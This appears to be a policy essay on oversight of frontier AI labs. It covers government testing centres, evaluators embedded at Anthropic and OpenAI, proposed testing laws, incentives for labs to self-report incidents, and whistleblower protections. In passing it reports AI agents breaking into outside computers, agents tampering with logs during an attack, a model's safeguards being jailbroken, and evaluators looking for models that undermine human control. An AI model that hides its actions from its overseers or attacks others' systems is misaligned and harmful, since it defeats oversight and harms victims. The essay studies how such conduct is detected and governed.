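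Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others told the Associated Press that being near the president could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from outside advisers.

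A good argument for the move is that testers who work beside Cairncross would be harder to leave out of the next decision like the Fable 5 shutdown. CAISI does not appear in the detailed accounts of that one. But Cairncross took part in the shutdown decision, and in June his office and Kratsios's asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. CAISI's leaders would report to officials who may already have decided what they want to do about a model.

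No published evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISSI finding. Outsiders would find it hard to detect a change, because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Members of Congress began asking why in August. If CAISSI resumed publication, outside researchers could at least compare its results with their own, whoever its staff reported to.

### Who gets to test first?

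On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

The administration's stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes sense for a model that can find flaws in government networks, because agencies would want to start patching before more people have it. A senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". But British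 testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, so if the policy already existed, it had not prevented that.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. It said it was working with the government to expand access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. Neither company would comment on the request.

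The White House backed down within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the Telegraph reported on 11 October that labs could again give the institute models before release without coming into conflict with the administration. The reversal did not require any lab to share anything. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the British government was preparing to push for international regulation.

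British testing is valuable to Americans partly because the institute can contradict both a lab and Washington, as its quick jailbreak of Fable 5 showed. Like any government body, the institute is subject to politics, but to British rather than American politics. The September request shows that this protects its conclusions better than it protects its access to models.

### Evaluators with desks at the labs

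In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and called on other labs to do the same. Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by mid-October six people from METR were working at Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools.

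METR had reviewed Anthropic's safety reports before, but on weaker terms. For one review, METR had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

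The first results came out on 5 November. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research, which matters because models that improve their successors could advance faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions made it harder for readers to check the report, even though deeper access had made it better informed.

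METR did use its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's judgement that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month search for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce will spend six weeks checking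 how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour.

The table compares the three arrangements with the fullest published terms. Apollo's terms come partly from its announcements, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", with internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
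| Publication | No company veto | Two reports; limits on using what employees say | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Non-public information; METR may disclose that it happened and whether it mattered | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; a board committee gets the full version |
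| Duration and control | Ongoing, at Anthropic's discretion | Four months | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |

Apollo's limit on using employees' statements could matter a lot. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can publicly report the refusal and explain how that limits its findings. The rule protects OpenAI against office rumours, but it also gives the company some control over what Apollo can publish from the employees most likely to know about a failure.

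Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's conditions. Transluce's access "is not comparable to" an employee's, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because the prototype responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. However, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will disclose which requests for access the company refused, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

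Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. By 4 December, Apollo had reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users.

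Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing. It studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

There are doubts about METR's independence as well. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. He argues that an auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties have not kept it from speaking out.

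His other objection is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors, while Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. The bad publicity may be enough to deter it while the public is paying attention. METR also cannot order either lab to stop doing anything.

### Should the law require testing?

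Legislation had support well before the autumn. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Amodei called for mandatory testing and audits, with government power to block or reverse a release if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, wanted a technically capable agency, outside audits and legal liability for companies. She also suggested assessing the most capable models inside each lab every few months. Companies are in a hurry just before a launch, and a check at that point misses models they use only internally.

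Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposed a general pause but proposed a law for frontier labs with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. Under the law, the government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), repeating his accusation of October 2025. Even a law that spared small start-ups could favour the leading labs over a company trying to catch up, because that company would face the same compliance costs with less revenue. But the waiting period would restrict whichever lab had the strongest model, which in 2026 was often Anthropic.

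A statute giving evaluators a legal right of entry could fix the main weakness of the private arrangements, which is that labs can refuse to host evaluators or withdraw their invitations. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market", which is a good reason not to rely on labs to volunteer.

Legislation alone would not keep politics out. If Congress let CAISSI block training while its leaders answered to the White House, officials would have a stronger tool than the export order they used in June and would be just as free to act on distrust. A law could reduce that danger by protecting the centre's director from dismissal without cause, requiring the centre to publish its conclusions, and letting companies challenge its decisions in court.

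Voluntary restraint also carries a legal risk, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Public statements are weak evidence of a deal, and American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law. A private understanding between labs to delay new models would be much riskier.

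Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could hold safety talks, while Altman said the work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety findings rival labs may discuss, but it would not protect labs that agreed to hold back their products. A lab that waits 60 days because a statute requires it has made no such agreement.

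## Does punishing disclosure make companies disclose less?

Punishing companies for what they report probably makes them report less, mainly when nobody else would have found out. There are too few AI labs to measure this directly. Research on pilots, factories and cyber defenders offers partial answers, and there the fear of detection seems to encourage reporting at least as much as the promise of leniency does.

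### When reporting pays

Suppose the fictional lab Halden discovers that one of its agents broke into a supplier's computers during a test. If Halden cares only about its expected losses, it will report the break-in when

q × S < d × (S + P)

Here q is the chance that reporting brings a sanction, and S is what the sanction would cost. The chance that officials find out anyway if Halden stays silent is d, and P is the extra penalty for concealment. The numbers below are invented, with S = 100 and P = 50.

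| Situation | q | d | Expected loss from reporting | Expected loss from silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 | 30 | Neither |
| Discovery becomes likelier | 0.3 | 0.4 | 30 | 60 | Report |
| Officials punish more reports | 0.6 | 0.2 | 60 | 30 | Stay silent |
| Both changes together | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60 | 60 | Neither |

Leaks raise d, and so do warnings from other companies, such as Amazon's in June. An export order that follows an honest report raises q, because other labs will expect the same treatment. Both happened in 2026, and the last row shows that their effects can cancel out. A steady reporting rate would therefore not prove that sanctions had no effect on labs.

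Officials could also raise P, but that works poorly when discovery is unlikely. In the third row, P would have to rise from 50 to 200 to make Halden indifferent again.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, Halden already knows about the break-in. But a lab often has to search old records to find one, as Anthropic did in July. A lab that never searches has nothing to conceal, so if outsiders discover the break-in, it risks S but not P. At the starting point above, Halden's expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 if it stays ignorant and 30 if it finds the break-in and reports it. Harsher penalties for concealment don't change this, so officials would have to punish reports less often or penalise labs for failing to look.

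The sum leaves out one benefit of searching, which is that a lab can only fix the faults it knows about. A lab may also report because its staff think they should, or because it wants the victim's help.

Sanctions and leaks can also change what people write down. An engineer who expects a newspaper or an attorney general to read her messages may call a colleague instead, which leaves investigators with fewer records. A lab that expects bad results to bring a sanction can also give outside testers less time or a narrower assignment. In both cases the lab might still report everything it knows, and officials would see no drop in its reporting.

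The economists Rablen and Samuel modelled self-reporting in an industry with a few large firms. When the regulator controlled only the size of the fine and the chance of an audit, introducing self-reporting could raise or lower compliance, depending on how competitive the industry was. Frontier AI has only a handful of firms, so results from thousands of factories may not apply to it.

### Pilots and near misses

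On 1 January 1968 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped punishing pilots who reported near collisions in the air, because it wanted enough reports to learn how to prevent collisions. It ended the immunity on 31 December 1971, saying that later data had confirmed its early findings, according to the official chronology quoted in *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a blog post. Without counts of reports from before and after the policy changed, we can conclude only that the FAA expected immunity to make pilots more forthcoming.

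The Aviation Safety Reporting System was a response to the 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514 into a mountain near Washington. Another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain weeks earlier, but the industry had no routine way to pass on the warning. Flying's *ASRS* explains that the system, which dates from 1975, was meant to fill this gap. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which can't suspend anyone's licence. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes NASA as a "third party".

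Under the rule reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, the FAA may not use these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the mistake from radar or a controller, it can record a violation but not impose a penalty, provided that the pilot reported within 10 days and the mistake was neither deliberate nor criminal. *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy* adds that a pilot can use this immunity only once every five years. Dyer, a flight instructor, wrote the article to defend the programme when it came under review, nearly 50 years after it began.

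Pilots and safety specialists admire the system, but its effect is hard to measure. In 2004 Congress's auditors found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating it.

Even simple counts of reports can mislead. After President Reagan fired most of the country's air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA cited a fall in reported near collisions as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group obtained the raw reports and found that many had never reached the agency's database. The FAA then raised its 1984 figure from 299 to 589, according to *Aviation Safety*, a briefing for Congress (Moore 1987). In 1985, there were 777 reported near collisions but only 24 collisions, the second-lowest total in 20 years. Similarly, OpenAI's 19 published cases of agent misconduct don't mean it is less safe than a lab that has published none.

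The aviation system would suit individual AI engineers better than AI companies. There are many thousands of pilots, so NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report and still pass on the lesson. If an agency described an incident involving 1,200 agents and an unreleased prototype, people in the industry would guess which lab it meant. Frontier AI also has no obvious equivalent of NASA. The Commerce Department's testing centre has the technical staff, but the same department imposed the June export controls.

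The 10-day limit could also cause disputes, because it can run from the day the person learned of the mistake or the day they should have learned of it. Anthropic took months to detect some of its agents' break-ins, so officials might say it should have known sooner.

### Factories that report themselves

The closest comparison for a company is the Audit Policy that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 1995. A factory that finds a violation through its own checks can get the penalty reduced or waived if it tells the EPA within 21 days, fixes the problem, usually within 60 days, and takes steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities used it between 1997 and 2003.

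In a 2008 paper, Michael Toffel, a business professor, and Jodi Short, then a sociologist, matched 688 facilities that had reported themselves with about 19,300 that had not. Matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two preceding years. The researchers followed both groups for up to five years afterwards.

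| Change after self-reporting, compared with matched facilities | All | Clean record | Past violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |
| Government inspections | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |

For the average facility, the first figure meant about 0.35 fewer releases a year, from a starting level of 1.7. Inspectors therefore seem to have rewarded disclosure, and the facilities they rewarded did improve. But the matching couldn't account for managers' intentions. A manager who had already decided to run a cleaner plant might both report a violation and repair the storage tanks. The release figures also come from the facilities' own reports.

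Not every official viewed disclosure favorably. A former EPA attorney told the researchers that the agency tended to treat it as a "red flag". One inspector said he would be more suspicious of a company that reported itself, because a mistake in one area suggested mistakes in others. Another said she would be less suspicious. In hazardous waste enforcement, but not in air pollution enforcement, facilities with poor records seem to have benefited more from self-reporting than those with good records.

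This research measures what followed disclosure more than what persuades a company to disclose. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007), Toffel and Short concluded from earlier studies that companies are most likely to report themselves "when they fear they will get caught". In their own earlier work, facilities that had recently faced an inspection or prosecution were more likely to report themselves, but other research on the same policy found no such effect.

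Leniency alone may not make companies look harder for problems. A survey of 988 manufacturing plants in the late 1990s compared states that gave self-audits legal protection, states with a milder policy and states with neither. More than three quarters of the plants audited themselves, and the rate of self-auditing did not differ significantly between the three groups.

Companies offered leniency may also confess mostly to trivial violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found by its usual methods. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor and more likely to involve a failure to file the right reports.

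Anthropic's July report doesn't fit that pattern, because it described serious break-ins that the victims Anthropic reached had not noticed. This suggests Anthropic either expected a fairly mild response or cared about more than its expected losses.

An AI version of the Audit Policy could have covered Anthropic's report, which came six days after the company found the incidents, though officials might have argued over whether the harm was serious. The bigger difference is that the EPA can send inspectors to factories to check compliance with a long list of rules. Officials rarely have a comparable way to find what an AI lab hasn't reported, so a promise of leniency gives labs less reason to disclose.

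### Companies that share cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of a cyberattack, such as the address of a malicious server, if they follow the act's rules. It also provides an antitrust exemption, keeps the information out of public-records requests and limits regulators' use of it against companies' lawful activities. Congress let the protections lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived them that November, at first only until the end of January 2026.

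Protection from lawsuits did not guarantee that companies would share information. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the volume of threat indicators shared through the main federal system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, even though the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act was in force throughout. Companies also need to get something useful back, and the system has to be easy to use.

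The subject is close to frontier AI, but the incentives are different. A bank that shares an attacker's address is usually a victim or a bystander, whereas a lab that reports its own agent admits that it caused the harm. The act fits warnings about jailbreaks better. It covers methods of defeating a "security control", which might include a way past a model's safeguards, although Congress wrote it with attacks on computer networks in mind.

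### Starting gently and escalating

The best-known account of how to combine leniency with punishment is *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. Officials start at the wide base, with persuasion. If a company resists, they move up to a warning letter, then a fine, then criminal prosecution, and finally the suspension or loss of its licence. When the company starts to cooperate, they move back down.

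The reasoning comes from game theory. If a company and a regulator deal with each other only once, the company may gain by cheating a trusting regulator, and the regulator may gain by punishing an honest company. If they expect to deal with each other for years, each can reciprocate cooperation and penalize cheating, so cooperation becomes the better choice for both. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator with a severe sanction in reserve can rely mostly on persuasion, because companies know the sanction can follow. In the model, an honest first report should carry a low q, and concealment should carry a high P.

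In June 2026 officials moved from a telephone request to a worldwide licence requirement in one afternoon. They had few intermediate options, such as a formal warning or a modest fine for a weak safeguard. They lifted the controls when Anthropic made its commitments, as the theory recommends. But Lutnick's letter gave no criteria for reimposing them, so another lab couldn't predict how officials would treat a flaw it reported itself.

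The theory works less well for urgent dangers. If a flaw in a model lets strangers attack hospitals, officials can't spend a month on persuasion. They may need to stop the model first and judge the company's conduct afterwards. But an emergency order harms the company just as much whatever their motive. Officials could limit that harm by giving the order a short expiry date and saying publicly that it is not a finding of misconduct.

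Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators and companies might become too comfortable with each other. They proposed giving public interest groups a seat in the negotiations and access to the regulator's information. The White House did roughly the reverse in August, when it went over its unpublished review framework with selected companies.

### What labs must report to the states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the risk is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The office will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. The incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill.

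The definition is narrow. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an incident counts if:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

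A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Many of the incidents that labs disclosed in 2026 probably fall outside this list, and Claude's false murder tip certainly does. The log tampering by OpenAI's agents before and during the Hugging Face attack might come under the last item, but the company could argue that catastrophic risk had not materially risen.

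New York's RAISE Act sets a stricter deadline. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, but they can't sue under the act, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. A victim such as Hugging Face could therefore tell the state about an attack before the lab did, which raises d.

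The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, after lawmakers cut the limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A $1 million penalty for concealment would matter little to a lab that fears losing billions, as Anthropic did from the Pentagon sanctions. Neither law promises a company leniency for reporting.

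### Protection for employees

SB 53 also protects some lab employees. A developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing information, or enforce a contract that forbids the disclosure, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the information shows a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

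A whistleblower can sue for damages and legal costs if the company retaliates. The company must also give its directors and officers quarterly summaries of internal reports, unless the allegations concern them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a member of Halden's testing team and a billing engineer both saw evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the law would protect only the tester. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, one advocate who had wanted broader protection said lawmakers had "winnowed" it down to certain people in certain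 parts of a company. Luskin (2025) also criticized the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but welcomed the secure internal channel and the duty to post employees' rights at work.

The engineer has some protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry. But that law protects reports of lawbreaking, and a dangerous model may not break any law. The institute also warns that state officials need access to experts to evaluate the reports they receive.

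Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers "AI security vulnerabilities" as well as violations of law. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own bosses, and those punished for it could get their jobs back with double back pay. Grassley argues that companies' nondisclosure and severance agreements discourage people from speaking up. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the committee handling it. The bill was still in that committee in early June 2026. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

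| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Bill; in committee as of June 2026 |
| Company's deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours | None |
| Workers it protects | Staff responsible for the gravest safety risks | Mainly a reporting law; workers can use the state's general whistleblower law | People working on AI |
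| Whom they may tell | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, internal investigators | Supervisors and public bodies, under the general law | Congress, Justice Department, employer |
| Leak to the press | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Leaks to the press

None of these measures would protect an employee who sends a document to a journalist. A 2016 federal trade secrets law protects someone who confidentially gives a secret to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not someone who gives it to a newspaper. The First Amendment doesn't help either, because it restricts the government, not private employers.

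It would have been hard for whistleblower laws to protect the people who leaked the 2026 memos, even if the laws covered disclosures to more recipients. Amodei's memo was about politics and a rival's contract. In his, Altman told staff that the government would approve GPT-5.6's early customers one by one, which mattered to the public but revealed no catastrophic danger and no crime by OpenAI. Amazon's warning is a different case because whistleblower laws protect workers from their employers, not one company from another.

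Steering employees towards officials rather than the press makes sense, because a newspaper that prints a working jailbreak also gives it to criminals. But this depends on employees believing that officials will act competently and keep employees' names secret. Someone who has seen a dispute over a bypass lead to a worldwide shutdown within a day might hesitate to report even a real danger to the government.

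British employment law offers a compromise. It can protect a worker who goes to the press if she reasonably believes what she discloses is true, isn't doing it for money, and acts reasonably in the circumstances. She must also have already raised the problem with her employer or a regulator, or have had good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Under a similar rule, a Halden engineer whose warning a federal agency had not answered for two months could show a reporter that the danger existed. She would have a stronger case if she left out the instructions for exploiting it.
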